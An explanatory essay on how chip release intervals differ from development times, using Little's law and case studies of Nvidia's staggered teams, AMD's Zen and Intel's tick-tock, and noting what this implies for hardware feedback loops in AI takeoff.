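# Release interval and development time in chip design: why yearly chips still take years to make

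## Two different numbers: how often chips ship and how long each one takes

A leading-edge processor takes several years to develop, but companies release a new one about once a year by running several development programs at once, each starting some months after the last. Apple, for instance, puts a new processor into the iPhone every autumn and begins work on each one three or four years before it goes on sale. The difference between release interval and development time matters to people who study AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many of them expect a hardware feedback loop, in which AI helps to design better chips, which run better AI, which designs better chips again. The speed of this loop depends on how long an improvement takes to get from a design into working chips, which can't be worked out from launch dates alone.

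The release interval, C, is the time between one product launch and the next in the same line. Companies often call it their cadence. A program is the whole effort to develop one chip, and its development time, L (for latency), runs from the first definition of the chip to volume shipment.

### From first definition to volume shipment

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) splits a chip program into thirteen stages. (EDA, electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips.) In practice, the stages overlap, and a fault found late sends engineers back to earlier ones. AnySilicon, a trade website, advises planners to allow time for repeated work in each phase and never to treat the schedule as a single date.

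A chip program begins with planners, who pick the market and set targets for performance, power, silicon area and cost. Architects then work out the microarchitecture, the processor's internal organisation: which blocks it needs, how large its on-chip memories should be, and how data moves between them. They also need to know what the factory will be able to make. Most chip companies own no factory and buy manufacturing from a foundry such as TSMC of Taiwan, which describes each process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) in a process design kit, a package of rules and models. According to Wong and colleagues, the foundries' closest customers, among them Apple, Nvidia and AMD, get access to a new process three or more years before production. In *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster*, conducted late in 2025, the chip analyst Ian Cutress spoke of a design cycle of two or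 three years and, in addition, five to seven years of "pathfinding", the early exploration with foundries and other partners.

In logic design, engineers turn the architecture into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the chip on each tick of its clock. Only about 20 to 30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip is new custom logic. The rest comes from earlier designs or from vendors who license ready-made blocks. Checking the code can take more labour than writing it. Verification engineers simulate the design against enormous numbers of test cases and, for some critical blocks, prove mathematically that a given fault cannot occur. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of total project effort, and describe teams under pressure to cut validation cycles from years to months. When the tests cover what they should and no serious bugs remain,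 the team freezes the RTL. Software developers start work before the chip exists by using emulators, which are racks of reprogrammable hardware that imitate the design at a small fraction of its final speed.

Physical design turns the frozen code into a chip layout. Software converts the RTL into a network of logic gates, places the gates on the die and routes the wires between them. Engineers then fix whatever is too slow or draws too much power, and run the tools again. Chen writes in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that a problem at the design layer used to take weeks to fix, or a full quarter in hard cases, but that teams can now often contain it within days. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that have to be adapted to each new manufacturing process. At Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, this used to take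 eight engineers ten months. AI running on a single GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI) now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, although Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, does not think AI is close to designing a whole processor on its own.

Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to the foundry for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip, which cost tens of millions of dollars on an advanced node. It then takes wafers through thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues give eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon and, in their summary of the stages, three to four months for fabrication. Customers can pay for priority and save several weeks.

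The first version of a chip to come back from the factory, called A0, often disappoints. AMD's original Zen processor, launched in 2017, at first ran only when engineers kept it very cold, as its chief architect, Mike Clark, told Cutress (2021) in *AnandTech Interviews Mike Clark, AMD's Chief Architect of Zen*. Correcting the silicon requires a new version, or stepping, with new masks for at least some layers and another trip through the factory, which adds months. It is less clear how often this happens. Wong and colleagues write that A0 rarely goes into production, whereas Papermaster told Cutress that AMD aims to put A0 into production for almost every GPU, because a GPU's programmability lets it tolerate more flaws. Both accounts may be right, since Papermaster was describing a target rather than results. For its CPUs (general-purpose processors), AMD has typically planned on two passes,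 but Papermaster now wants one pass across the whole range because masks and test samples have become so expensive.

Qualification follows. Engineers run chips hot, usually for 72 to 168 hours, to expose the ones that would fail early. Chips for aircraft and cars may need up to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Meanwhile, partners try out sample boards with drivers and operating systems. Then the factory raises its output, which also takes time. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's next AI processors, the Rubin generation, were in "full production". Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight* reported that they would ship to customers such as Amazon and Microsoft in the second half of the year, roughly six months later at the earliest.

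Everything before tape-out is design work, which people do on computers. Mask-making, fabrication, packaging, burn-in and the production ramp are physical. Testing first silicon involves both, because engineers find a fault in the laboratory, fix it in the design and then wait for the factory again. Two passes through the factory at two to four months each, plus a six-month ramp, take roughly ten to fourteen months, or between a fifth and a third of a four-year program. *How a chip is designed*, an introductory essay written with AI governance in mind, remarks on how digital the design process feels. It notes that many recent analyses of AI takeoff rest partly on AI accelerating hardware. It describes AI-driven improvement in design as a realistic possibility, but says an expert should analyze the question more deeply. That judgement applies to the design work, which takes up most of the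 four years, and not to the months in the factory.

### Programs in progress

Suppose a company starts a program every January and each program takes 48 months. The one that starts in January 2023 ships in January 2027, the next in January 2028, and so on. In the middle of 2026 the company has four programs under way, those of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, each at a different stage. In general, for a steady pipeline,

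N = L / C

where N is the average number of programs in progress. With L at 48 months and C at 12, N is four.

This is a form of Little's law, a theorem about queues that Little proved in a 1961 paper and revisits in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). Textbooks write the law as L = λW, where L here means the number of items in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the time each one spends inside. If a chip program starts every C months, λ is 1/C and W is the development time, which gives the formula above. Weisstein and Stover, in *Little's Law*, give the example of a college that admits 6,000 students a year and keeps them for two years on average, so it has 12,000 enrolled.

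Little's law holds whatever the spread of arrival times or service times and whatever the order of service, provided the system is stable and stationary, meaning that its average behaviour does not drift (Third Bit, *Little's Law*, 2026). So some programs may take three years and others five; L is then their average. Chip companies are not always this steady. A newcomer that starts one program a year from nothing launches no products for four years, and a company that is expanding has more in progress than its recent launches would suggest. Cancelled programs also distort the count, because they occupy engineers for a time but never lead to a launch. Clark told Cutress, for example, that AMD had worked on one of Zen's features earlier, in a project that it then cancelled.

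If the company doubles its teams so that eight programs are in progress, and each program still takes 48 months, the release interval falls to 48 / 8, or six months. Customers see a new chip twice as often, but each chip is still based on a definition that is four years old. An engineer with a new idea waits less time for the next program to start, but the chip still takes 48 months after that.

AMD works in the same way, but at a slower rate. Papermaster told Cutress (2019), in *An Interview with AMD's CTO Mark Papermaster*, that the company kept to a cadence of 12 to 18 months with a "constantly leapfrogging set of design teams". An idea that did not fit one team's deadline went to the next team. These overlapping teams start at staggered dates, so together they launch more often than any one of them could.

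N counts programs, but a program needs different numbers of people at different stages. *Global Product Development in Semiconductor industry* (Park, 2008), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Intel's architects and managers, describes a typical Intel project as needing only a small fraction of its peak staff during planning and architecture, and running short of people near the end. Park criticized Intel for giving each project to a single site, because engineers there could sit idle early on while another site badly needed help. A company running four programs at once may therefore not need four full teams, if it can move people between programs.

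The interval between launches has sometimes been longer than the development time. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that Intel's engineers moved on to the 386 in 1982 and launched it in 1985, then started the 486 in 1986 and launched it in 1989. Each chip took about three years to develop, and the launches were four years apart. The ratio of development time to interval, L / C, is three quarters, so Intel had one program under way on this line most of the time and none for the rest. Albert Yu, who ran the microprocessor division, held that Intel needed to keep "a two year beat to develop a new microprocessor". He could have meant the interval or the development time, but neither was two years for these chips.

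### Estimating development time from outside

Companies advertise their launch dates but say less about when development starts. In the press release presenting Rubin, Huang referred to NVIDIA's "annual cadence" (NVIDIA, 2026). Papermaster told Cutress that AMD's public roadmap covers the current generation and the next two, and that the company says little about the teams working further ahead. In a publicity video in April 2018, about a year after the first Zen chips went on sale, Clark said he was working on Zen 5. By his own account, he "got a little flak" for saying so.

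Such remarks are one way to estimate L. Clark told Cutress that the original Zen started in 2012 and took five years to reach production. For Zen 5, TechRadar's *AMD is already working on advanced Zen 5 processors* reported Clark's remark of April 2018, and Wccftech's *AMD commits to use most advanced process each generation* records the announcement at the Computex trade show in 2024, which gives an estimate of about six years.

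Little's law can also be used in reverse, to check a development time against the number of chips in progress and the interval between releases. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a wine drinker who has about 160 bottles in her cellar and buys eight a month. Dividing 160 by eight shows that she keeps a bottle for an average of 20 months. For AMD, Tom's Hardware's *An interview with AMD's Mike Clark, the Father of Zen* counts five generations of Zen in seven years, which makes four intervals of about 21 months. In April 2018 four generations were unfinished, Zen 2 to Zen 5. Multiplying four by 21 months gives a development time of seven years. This is somewhat longer than the six years given by the dates for Zen 5, as expected, because the count includes a program that had barely begun.

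The weak point is that "working on" a generation can include very early planning. In October 2021 Cutress did the arithmetic and asked Clark whether he was now working on Zen 8. Clark replied that Cutress had "done the math pretty well". If he meant yes, AMD was working on five generations at once, though the last may have been only a few architects and a slide deck.

Tape-out and first-silicon dates are firmer evidence because they mark definite events, but they give only a lower bound on development time, since most of the design work comes before tape-out. Dates for a manufacturing process can also help. In September 2022, early customers for Intel's 18A process had a preliminary design kit and were preparing test chips for tape-out by the end of the year. By March 2023, Intel had shared version 0.5 of the kit with its lead customers, and Wong and colleagues say that real chip design typically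 begins with a kit at that stage. Intel launched its first 18A processors, Panther Lake, 34 months later, in January 2026. The kit dates don't show when work on Panther Lake itself began, and Intel's designers may well have defined the product earlier, but nearly three years for the work after definition fits what designers say.

The remaining method measures the time from an event that no planner could have foreseen to the first chip conceived in response. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a company that defined a new chip because of it and needed four years would reach volume shipment around the end of 2026. This method can overestimate L by up to C, because the response has to wait for the next program to start. It can also underestimate L, because companies alter chips that are already in development, and a chip adapted halfway through will look like one conceived after the event.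 Clark said outsiders would be surprised at how quickly AMD can respond to a competitor.

All these figures depend on the start and end points used, so reports of three years and five years may describe the same chip. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in AnandTech's *Making AMD Tick* that AMD has engineers working on products at least three to four years ahead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, she gave five years, or sometimes longer, counting from a product's first concept or even earlier. Cutress's two or three years cover the design cycle but not pathfinding. The end point may be tape-out, the launch event, "full production" or delivery. For Rubin, the last two were about half a year apart.

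### New designs and refreshes

The release interval also depends on what counts as a new chip. A refresh revises an existing design without introducing a new microarchitecture, so it is quicker to make. Clark told Cutress that the market wants a product every year, and that a company keeps refreshing while it waits for "the new big thing". Counting both refreshes and new designs gives a shorter interval than counting new designs alone.

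AMD's release interval depends on which releases are counted. Five numbered generations in seven years give an interval of 21 months. TechRadar describes the second generation of Ryzen, AMD's brand for PCs, as using Zen+, a refinement of the original Zen. Counting Zen+ as well shortens the interval to about 17 months, which is within Papermaster's 12 to 18. Clark, who focuses on the processor core, said AMD redesigns it from the ground up about every three years, with one large derivative in between that takes 12 to 18 months. He thinks a second derivative is seldom worth the effort, because by then engineers are bolting additions on to the existing design.

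So the same company has a release interval of 17, 21 or 36 months, depending on which products are counted. Little's law holds for each interval as long as L is the average development time of the same set of products. Combining an interval from one set with a development time from another is a mistake. Dividing Zen's five years of development by the 17-month interval gives an estimate of three and a half new designs in progress, while dividing by the three-year interval for ground-up redesigns gives fewer than two.

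## Nvidia in the late 1990s: three teams and a chip every six months

Nvidia began in 1993 as a designer of graphics chips for PCs. Its first product, the NV1, cost nearly $15 million to develop and sold badly, which left the company short of cash. According to Richard Rumelt's *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), Nvidia then set up three development teams, each working to an eighteen-month cycle from start to market. It staggered their schedules so that together they would deliver a new product every six months.

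Suppose team A starts its first chip at the beginning of month 1, team B at the beginning of month 7 and team C at the beginning of month 13, and each team starts its next chip as soon as it finishes one.

| Months | Team A | Team B | Team C | Ships at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Chip 1, first third | | | |
| 7–12 | Chip 1, second third | Chip 2, first third | | |
| 13–18 | Chip 1, last third | Chip 2, second third | Chip 3, first third | Chip 1 |
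| 19–24 | Chip 4, first third | Chip 2, last third | Chip 3, second third | Chip 2 |
| 25–30 | Chip 4, second third | Chip 5, first third | Chip 3, last third | Chip 3 |
| 31–36 | Chip 4, last third | Chip 5, second third | Chip 6, first third | Chip 4 |

Every chip in the table takes eighteen months to develop, so customers get nothing for the first year and a half, then a chip every six months. From month 13 onwards, three programs are always under way, which agrees with the formula N = L / C = 18 / 6 = 3.

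The extra teams shorten the time a new idea takes to reach the market, but by less than they shorten the time between launches. Suppose an engineer can have an idea at any time but can only add it at the start of a program. With three teams, she waits an average of three months for the next program to begin, and the chip then takes 18 months, for a total of 21. With one team, the average wait is nine months and the total is 27. Tripling the number of teams therefore triples the number of launches but cuts the average time from idea to product by only 22%.

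According to Rumelt, a company launching a chip every six months would have the better chip about 83% of the time against a rival on an eighteen-month cycle. This assumes that the newer chip is always better and that the two companies' launch dates are unrelated. At a random moment, Nvidia's latest chip is three months old on average, while the rival's is equally likely to be any age up to eighteen months. The rival's chip is therefore newer 3/18, or one sixth, of the time, and Nvidia's is newer the other five sixths. Development time does not affect the result if it is the same for both companies.

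### Spring and autumn PCs

Nvidia's six-month interval followed its customers' schedule. According to Nvidia's *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1* (1999), the draft prospectus for its initial public offering, PC makers and graphics card companies released new models as often as twice a year, typically in spring and fall, and chose the chips for them within a limited window each time. A chip that missed the window for the fall models might have to wait for the spring ones, so Nvidia could lose half a year of sales through a delay of a few weeks. With a single team on an eighteen-month cycle, it would have had a new chip for only one season in three.

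Tae Kim writes in *The Nvidia Way* (2024) that Jensen Huang worked this out with Michael Hara, the head of marketing, who had worked for several competitors. Huang then told his executives that he would restructure the engineering department "to line up with the refresh cycles".

### Measures against delay

On this schedule, a serious bug in the first silicon would make a team miss its season. According to Rumelt, Nvidia therefore spent heavily on simulation and emulation to find design errors before manufacture. The emulators also let programmers start writing drivers, the software through which games and the operating system use a graphics chip, four to six months before the first chips arrived. This shortened development because driver work could run alongside the design instead of waiting for silicon. But it could save months at most, and the eighteen-month cycle probably already included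 that saving.

Nvidia's prospectus supports the part about simulation. Nvidia told investors that some of its earlier products were late because the design tools then available could not fully simulate them. It listed IKOS Systems, which made emulation equipment, and Synopsys, which made design software, among its partners.

Kim describes another kind of emulation, which used a "resource manager" designed by Curtis Priem, an Nvidia founder. This was a layer of software on top of the hardware that could imitate features the chip lacked. The imitated features ran more slowly, but engineers could take more risks with the hardware. Nvidia also kept its drivers compatible from one chip to the next, so customers could change cards more easily and programmers did not have to start again with each generation.

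None of this helped with yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. The RIVA 128ZX, which began commercial shipment in March 1998, and the RIVA TNT, which followed in July, both ran into yield problems at TSMC. The 128ZX did not ship in volume until July, so its "start to market" time is four months longer if measured to volume shipments rather than first shipments.

### Two accounts of the three teams

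Kim, who calls the scheme "Three Teams, Two Seasons," says one team designed a new architecture while the other two worked in parallel on faster derivatives of it. In Rumelt's version, by contrast, the three teams look interchangeable, each with its own eighteen-month cycle.

The difference changes how many programs must run at once, because derivatives should be quicker to develop. If, for illustration, the new architecture took eighteen months and each of its two derivatives twelve, the average would be fourteen months. Launches every six months would then need only 14 / 6, or about 2.3, programs in progress on average. The teams would also depend on one another, since nobody can finish a derivative until the original architecture works, whereas one of three separate teams could fail without delaying the others.

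Nvidia's own documents don't settle whether Rumelt is right. The prospectus describes "concurrently developing multiple generations of devices using independent design teams", which sounds like his account. But it also describes specialised groups for software, hardware, chip layout, manufacturing process and architecture, which "act as a pipeline" for developing several products at once. Neither the prospectus nor the annual report that followed, Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (1999), gives the number of teams or the length of a cycle. The annual report lists 117 people in research and development at the end of January 1999. Split evenly among three teams, that would be 39 each, including the programmers, so it seems likely that some worked on more than one chip at a time.

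The dates differ too. Rumelt says Nvidia spent its remaining cash on emulation equipment and a new chip, which fits the time before the RIVA 128, its first success, began shipping in August 1997. Kim describes the reorganisation as Huang's response to a later production backlog and says it was in place by the end of 1999. The prospectus, filed in January 1999, already describes independent teams as the company's strategy. Perhaps Nvidia adopted the scheme gradually and named it later. DSHR's Blog's *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology* (2025), written by an early insider, calls the account of the early business in Kim's book detailed and consistent with his own memories. But he was there only for the first tenth of the company's history, until about 1996, so he can't confirm what Kim says about the three teams.

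### The launches, 1998 to 2002

The table lists Nvidia's fastest desktop chips from the RIVA TNT to the GeForce FX. The TNT and TNT2 dates are when each chip first shipped commercially, according to Nvidia's filings. The GeForce FX date is when it was announced, and the rest are launch dates.

| Chip | Date | Months since the last | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVA TNT | July 1998 | | New architecture |
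| RIVA TNT2 | April 1999 | 9 | Derivative |
| GeForce 256 | October 1999 | 6 | New architecture |
| GeForce2 | April 2000 | 6 | Derivative |
| GeForce2 Ultra | August 2000 | 4 | Faster version |
| GeForce3 | February 2001 | 6 | New architecture |
| GeForce3 Ti 500 | October 2001 | 8 | Faster version |
| GeForce4 | February 2002 | 4 | Derivative |
| GeForce FX | November 2002 | 9 | New architecture |

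Nvidia's eight launches in 52 months averaged one every six and a half months, very close to the plan. From the TNT2 to the GeForce4, the company had a new product for every spring and autumn, seven seasons in a row. But two of the eight, the GeForce2 Ultra and the GeForce3 Ti 500, were essentially existing chips running at higher speeds. Without them, the average interval is almost nine months.

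The derivatives were more substantial. For the TNT2, Nvidia moved the TNT design to a finer manufacturing process, raised its clock speeds and doubled its maximum memory to 32 megabytes. This was still much less work than designing the GeForce3, whose programmable shaders let developers write their own graphics effects.

New architectures came 15, 16 and 21 months apart, averaging a little over 17. Two other launches came between the GeForce 256 and the GeForce3, and two more between the GeForce3 and the GeForce FX. This pattern looks more like Kim's division of labour than Rumelt's three equal teams. The intervals also fit the eighteen months quite well if a single team designed the architectures one after another. But the launch dates in the table can't confirm this, because they would be the same if the architects had started each design while others were still finishing the last. In that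 case, each architecture took longer to develop than the gap between launches.

### The late GeForce FX

The GeForce FX, known inside Nvidia as NV30, should have been the company's chip for autumn 2002. Nvidia's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2003) dates its introduction to November 2002 and describes it as the company's first graphics processor on a 0.13-micron process. Few cards reached shops before early 2003. ATI, Nvidia's main rival, had been selling its Radeon 9700 PRO since late summer 2002.

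Nvidia's difficulties went beyond manufacturing. Kim reports that a legal dispute with Microsoft left Nvidia designing the chip without the specifications for the next version of Direct3D, the software standard that most PC games used. ATI had them from the start. Huang later called NV30 "an architectural disaster" and said that the software, architecture and chip-design teams had hardly communicated. The finished cards were slower, hotter and more expensive than ATI's. For several months in 2003 Nvidia's chip was newer than ATI's but worse, a case that the 83% figure leaves out.

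The NV30's delay did not hold up the rest of the sequence. Nvidia (2003) announced two cheaper members of the family, the GeForce FX 5600 and 5200, on 6 March. In May, The Register's *Nvidia admits GeForce FX 5800 ‘not successful’* reported that Huang had confirmed a replacement, the NV35, would launch the following week. That was six months after Nvidia announced the NV30 but only a few months after customers could buy one. Given how long a chip spends in the factory, the NV35's design must have been well advanced before the NV30 went on sale. Nvidia missed one season and then replaced its new flagship almost at once. It launched two flagships in the fifteen months from the GeForce4 in February 2002 to the NV35 in May 2003, so the average interval of seven and a half months hides the missed season.

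A strict rotation would have more trouble absorbing such a delay. If chip 4 in the schedule above runs six months late, it ships in month 42 instead of month 36, alongside chip 5. Team A then starts chip 7 six months late, and that chip ships alongside chip 8. One late program leaves one release season without a new chip every eighteen months until team A catches up or another team takes over some of its work. Nvidia kept the approach anyway, and its annual report for the year it announced the FX still lists independent teams working on several generations at once as its strategy.

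### "From 18 months to six months"

Retellings often describe the scheme as a cut in development time. Kim did so when he was interviewed about his book by the journalist Walt Hickey, speaking of Nvidia "accelerating the product cycle from 18 months to six months for a typical chip". The numbers are right if "product cycle" means the interval between launches, but "for a typical chip" wrongly implies that each chip took six months to develop. In Rumelt's account, a typical chip still took one team eighteen months, and Nvidia shortened the interval between launches to six months by adding teams.

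The two readings imply the same launch dates but very different response times. A company with a single team that developed each chip in six months would take nine months on average to bring a new idea to market, including the wait for the next program to start. A company with three teams on staggered eighteen-month cycles would take 21 months. After the Radeon 9700 PRO went on sale in late summer 2002, the first company could have released an answer designed from scratch by the following spring, while the second would have needed until early 2004. Nvidia's next new architecture, which it had probably begun before the Radeon appeared, came out in April 2004.

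## Intel's tick-tock: alternating a new process with a new design

Nvidia paid other companies to make its chips, but Intel ran its own factories, so it had to schedule new manufacturing processes as well as new chips. Starting with the Merom processor in 2006, Intel tried to change either the process or the design each year, a plan it called tick-tock. In a tick, it moved a proven design to a new process node with smaller transistors. In a tock, it put a new microarchitecture on the node that the last tick had proved. In a fact sheet, Intel (2007) promised a new "microarchitecture or manufacturing advance every year".

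Each microarchitecture therefore appeared twice, first on a node Intel had already used and a year later on a new one. The table lists the first nine steps, with the launch date of the first PC processors in each family.

| Product | Step | Process node | Microarchitecture | Launch | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merom | Tock | 65 nm | New | July 2006 | |
| Penryn | Tick | 45 nm (new) | Merom's | November 2007 | 16 |
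| Nehalem | Tock | 45 nm | New | November 2008 | 12 |
| Westmere | Tick | 32 nm (new) | Nehalem's | January 2010 | 14 |
| Sandy Bridge | Tock | 32 nm | New | January 2011 | 12 |
| Ivy Bridge | Tick | 22 nm (new) | Sandy Bridge's | April 2012 | 15 |
| Haswell | Tock | 22 nm | New | June 2013 | 14 |
| Broadwell | Tick | 14 nm (new) | Haswell's | September 2014 | 15 |
| Skylake | Tock | 14 nm | New | August 2015 | 11 |

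Intel planned to release a product every year, a major update every two years and a new platform every four, according to Park's thesis. A platform is the processor plus its supporting chips and circuit board. PC makers could plan their own models around this schedule. In practice, the launches came almost 14 months apart on average, and new microarchitectures about 27 months apart. By August 2015 Intel was 13 months behind a strict yearly schedule. It had lost 11 of those months by the time Haswell launched, before its trouble with the 14 nm process.

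A new design reached some customers later than others. According to the fact sheet, Intel took almost 15 months to bring Merom's microarchitecture to all of its Xeon server processors. It finished in September 2007, two months before the next tick reached the market.

### Separating process risk from design risk

According to SemiAccurate, a chip news site, Intel alternates because new processes and new architectures both tend to have early problems, and a company that introduces both at once is "essentially asking for trouble". If the first chips from the factory run too hot and Intel has changed both the transistors and the logic, its engineers must first work out which is to blame. When only one has changed, they can suspect the process after a tick, because much the same design already worked on the old node, and the design after a tock. BDTI, a consultancy, also describes the alternation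 as a way to minimize the execution risk for any one generation.

Intel had recently had both kinds of problem in one product, the Pentium 4. It had designed the chip's circuits to run at more than 5 GHz. Park blames the chip's high power consumption on combining these circuits with the latest, smallest transistors, which leaked current even when idle. The 2004 version, Prescott, came out late, reached only 3.8 GHz and used too much power for the performance it gave. Meanwhile, customers were turning to AMD's Opteron, a server processor that did more work per watt.

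Ivy Bridge and Haswell show how the separation worked. For Ivy Bridge, Intel built the Sandy Bridge microarchitecture on a new 22 nm process, with a new kind of transistor that stood up from the chip's surface instead of lying flat. Haswell then used the same process and transistors for a new microarchitecture. Shimpi (2012), in *Intel's Haswell Architecture Analyzed*, wrote that Haswell benefited from what Intel had learned from Ivy Bridge and from much work in the factories to reduce power consumption.

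But this protected the finished product more than the early design work. Intel's engineers began Haswell in about 2008, more than three years before the first 22 nm chips went on sale, so they had to rely on forecasts of how the process would behave, as a foundry's customers do when they start from a preliminary design kit. They benefited later, because the process was already in use when they were finishing the layout and testing the first silicon.

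The scheme also made each product depend on the one before. A tick needed a finished design to shrink, and a tock needed a working process. A long delay to either could hold up the products that followed, as later happened with Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm processes.

### Merom, Penryn and Nehalem

In the early 2000s Intel tried to develop a key product with teams at three sites in the United States and others in Israel and India. Park reports that the teams had trouble communicating across so many time zones and combining components they had designed with different tools. Intel cancelled about half of its projects in the restructuring that followed. It also began assigning each project to a single site or to two in the same time zone, a rule Park calls focused-site development.

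Intel assigned Merom to its design center in Haifa, Israel, which had designed the Pentium M, a low-power laptop processor. Intel wanted one core for laptops, desktops and servers, and the Haifa team based it on the Pentium M. Six months before Merom, Intel released Yonah, a two-core version of the Pentium M, on the same 65 nm process. Merom's designers could therefore make their larger changes using a process and a two-core arrangement that had already worked in a simpler chip. They limited the number of changes, adding 64-bit computing, which servers needed, but leaving multithreading (running two streams of instructions on one core) and higher bandwidth for a later tock.

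Penryn, the tick that followed, had to start while Haifa was still working on Merom. Intel gave it to two Californian sites, Santa Clara and Folsom, which are less than two hours apart by road. Both sent key engineers to Haifa for several quarters to learn the design and its tools by helping to finish Merom. Park calls this serial collaboration, in which one site takes over from another. A tick suited a two-site project because its designers could split it into fairly isolated blocks, but a manager told Park that Intel had divided Penryn mainly because no single site had enough people free.

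Park gives no start date for Penryn, but work on it overlapped with Haifa's work on Merom, which launched in July 2006. Penryn launched in November 2007, so it probably took at least 16 months to develop. Even a tick therefore seems to have taken longer than the planned year between launches.

The factories had more to change than the designers did. In the 45 nm process, Intel replaced the materials that form a transistor's switch with a new insulator and a metal gate. Intel said the dual-core Penryn measured 107 square millimetres, a quarter less than its 65 nm products, and used the same or less power. It expected four factories to be making 45 nm chips by mid-2008. The process had been in commercial use for a year when Nehalem, the second tock, arrived that November.

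Nehalem almost certainly came from Intel's site in Hillsboro, Oregon, though the evidence is indirect. AnandTech's *New Intel CEO Making Waves Rehiring Retired CPU Architects* names Glenn Hinton as one of Nehalem's lead architects and says he had also led the microarchitecture of the Pentium 4, which Park places in Oregon. Intel's launch material for Nehalem quoted Rani Borkar, a vice president, on the design effort, and The Interview Portal (2018) describes Borkar as later overseeing hundreds of engineers "in Hillsboro and around the world". Globes' *Intel's Sandy Bridge revolution engineered in Haifa* rules out Haifa, because it gives Core 2 Duo, the product name for Merom's generation, as the last PC architecture developed there before Sandy Bridge.

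Nehalem, the second tock, borrowed a good deal from earlier designs, although Intel described a tock as "an entirely new microarchitecture". In 2003 its architects could extend the Pentium 4's pipeline (the series of steps through which a processor takes each instruction), extend the older one on which Merom was based, or start from scratch. Hinton (2010) recalls in *Key Nehalem Choices* that they followed Merom because this meant smaller cores, less power and less engineering work. He thought the choice had probably reduced speed by 10 to 20% on programs that use a single core. Merom was then still three years from launch, so Nehalem's architects were building on a design that the Haifa team had yet to finish.

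### About five years for each new microarchitecture

Hinton's slides describe Intel's processors as "5+ year projects" and give start years for the first three tocks. Fudzilla's *Intel Chief Engineer talks Haswell’s 5-year journey* (2013) reported Borkar's remark that her group had begun work on Haswell five years earlier. Shlomit Weiss, who led the Skylake team, said in ISRAEL21c's *Intel Skylake made in Haifa* that they had worked on it "for over four years".

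| Microarchitecture | Lead site | Work began | Launch | Development time | Months since the last tock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merom | Haifa | 2001 | July 2006 | About 5 years | |
| Nehalem | Hillsboro | 2003 | November 2008 | 5 to 6 years | 28 |
| Sandy Bridge | Haifa | 2005 | January 2011 | 5 to 6 years | 26 |
| Haswell | Hillsboro | About 2008 | June 2013 | About 5 years | 29 |
| Skylake | Haifa | 2011 or earlier | August 2015 | Over 4 years | 26 |

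These figures run to the launch date, which may differ slightly from the date of volume shipment. The start dates are less certain. For Nehalem, Hinton excludes research done before 2003. The Haswell figure comes from a trade reporter's paraphrase of Borkar, so it could easily be off by some months.

Technion's *Intel's Sandy Bridge Chip Revolution* and Hinton both say that development of Sandy Bridge began in 2005, but Globes reported that the work took four years, which would mean a start in about 2007. Haifa was still finishing Merom in 2005, so perhaps a few architects began Sandy Bridge then and most of the engineers joined once Merom was done. Something similar happened with Nehalem, whose architects had settled most of the microarchitecture by mid-2004, though most of the detailed engineering took place from 2005 to 2007. If Weiss's "over four years" for Skylake also leaves out the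 early architecture work, Skylake may have taken as long as the others.

Tick-tock does not seem to have made development faster. *Comms held Pentium 4 team together*, an article about the chip's engineers, describes a five-year development cycle for the Pentium 4, which came out in 2000, well before tick-tock. The 386 and 486 had taken about three years each in the 1980s, but they were far simpler. For Sandy Bridge, Intel put the graphics and main processors on one piece of silicon with over a billion transistors. Globes reported that more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at the peak, over eight times Nvidia's whole research and development staff in early 1999.

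Intel could have working chips more than a year before launch. According to BDTI, Intel first demonstrated Sandy Bridge in September 2009 and began volume production 16 months later, in January 2011. Testing, correction and preparation for sale therefore took about a quarter of the whole program, even though Intel had already brought the manufacturing process into production with Westmere.

Since each tock took five years to develop and a new one came out every 27 months, Intel must have been developing a little over two new microarchitectures at a time on average, besides the ticks. Hinton's dates fit this average. Intel was working on three at the end of 2005 (Merom, Nehalem and Sandy Bridge) and on the last two of these a year later.

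The tocks alternated between Haifa and Hillsboro. *Israel Inside*, a history of Intel's research and development in Israel, attributes Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge to the Israeli team and says Haswell was largely designed in the United States. Computer Power User (2013) credits Haswell to the Oregon team. Each site therefore released a new microarchitecture every 54 or 55 months. This is slightly shorter than most of the development times in the table, so a site had to begin its next tock before it had finished the last. With the two sites half a cycle apart, Intel could launch a tock about every 27 months, and it released ticks in between.

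Although Intel launched chips every year, a new idea took far longer to reach customers. If it could only be added at the start of a tock, the average wait for the next tock was 14 months and the launch came five years later, for a total of a little over six years.

In 2004, Hinton's team considered giving Nehalem circuits that could process 256 bits of data at once, twice the usual width. These would have sped up media programs, but they would also have made the chip larger and increased its power use, with less benefit for servers and laptops. The team left them out in favour of four cores and multithreading. Intel introduced 256-bit processing, as AVX, in Sandy Bridge, between six and seven years after the team had discussed it.

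### Guessing the market and changing course

Architects who start five years ahead have to guess what people will want. According to Shimpi, they ask companies such as Apple and Microsoft what software those companies expect to be running in four years, then choose features that fit their limits on power, area and schedule. When work on Nehalem began, even dual-core processors were two or three years away, but its architects wanted to put four cores into ordinary high-end PCs.

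They were also unsure how to share power among the cores. Many programs would still use only one core, and a chip that reserved power for all four would run those programs more slowly than necessary. They added Turbo Mode, which switches off idle cores and lets the others run faster. Hinton says the team decided that it "must have flexible means to tune late in project", so it added a small controller running its own software. Engineers could then adjust the rules for sharing power long after they had fixed most of the hardware.

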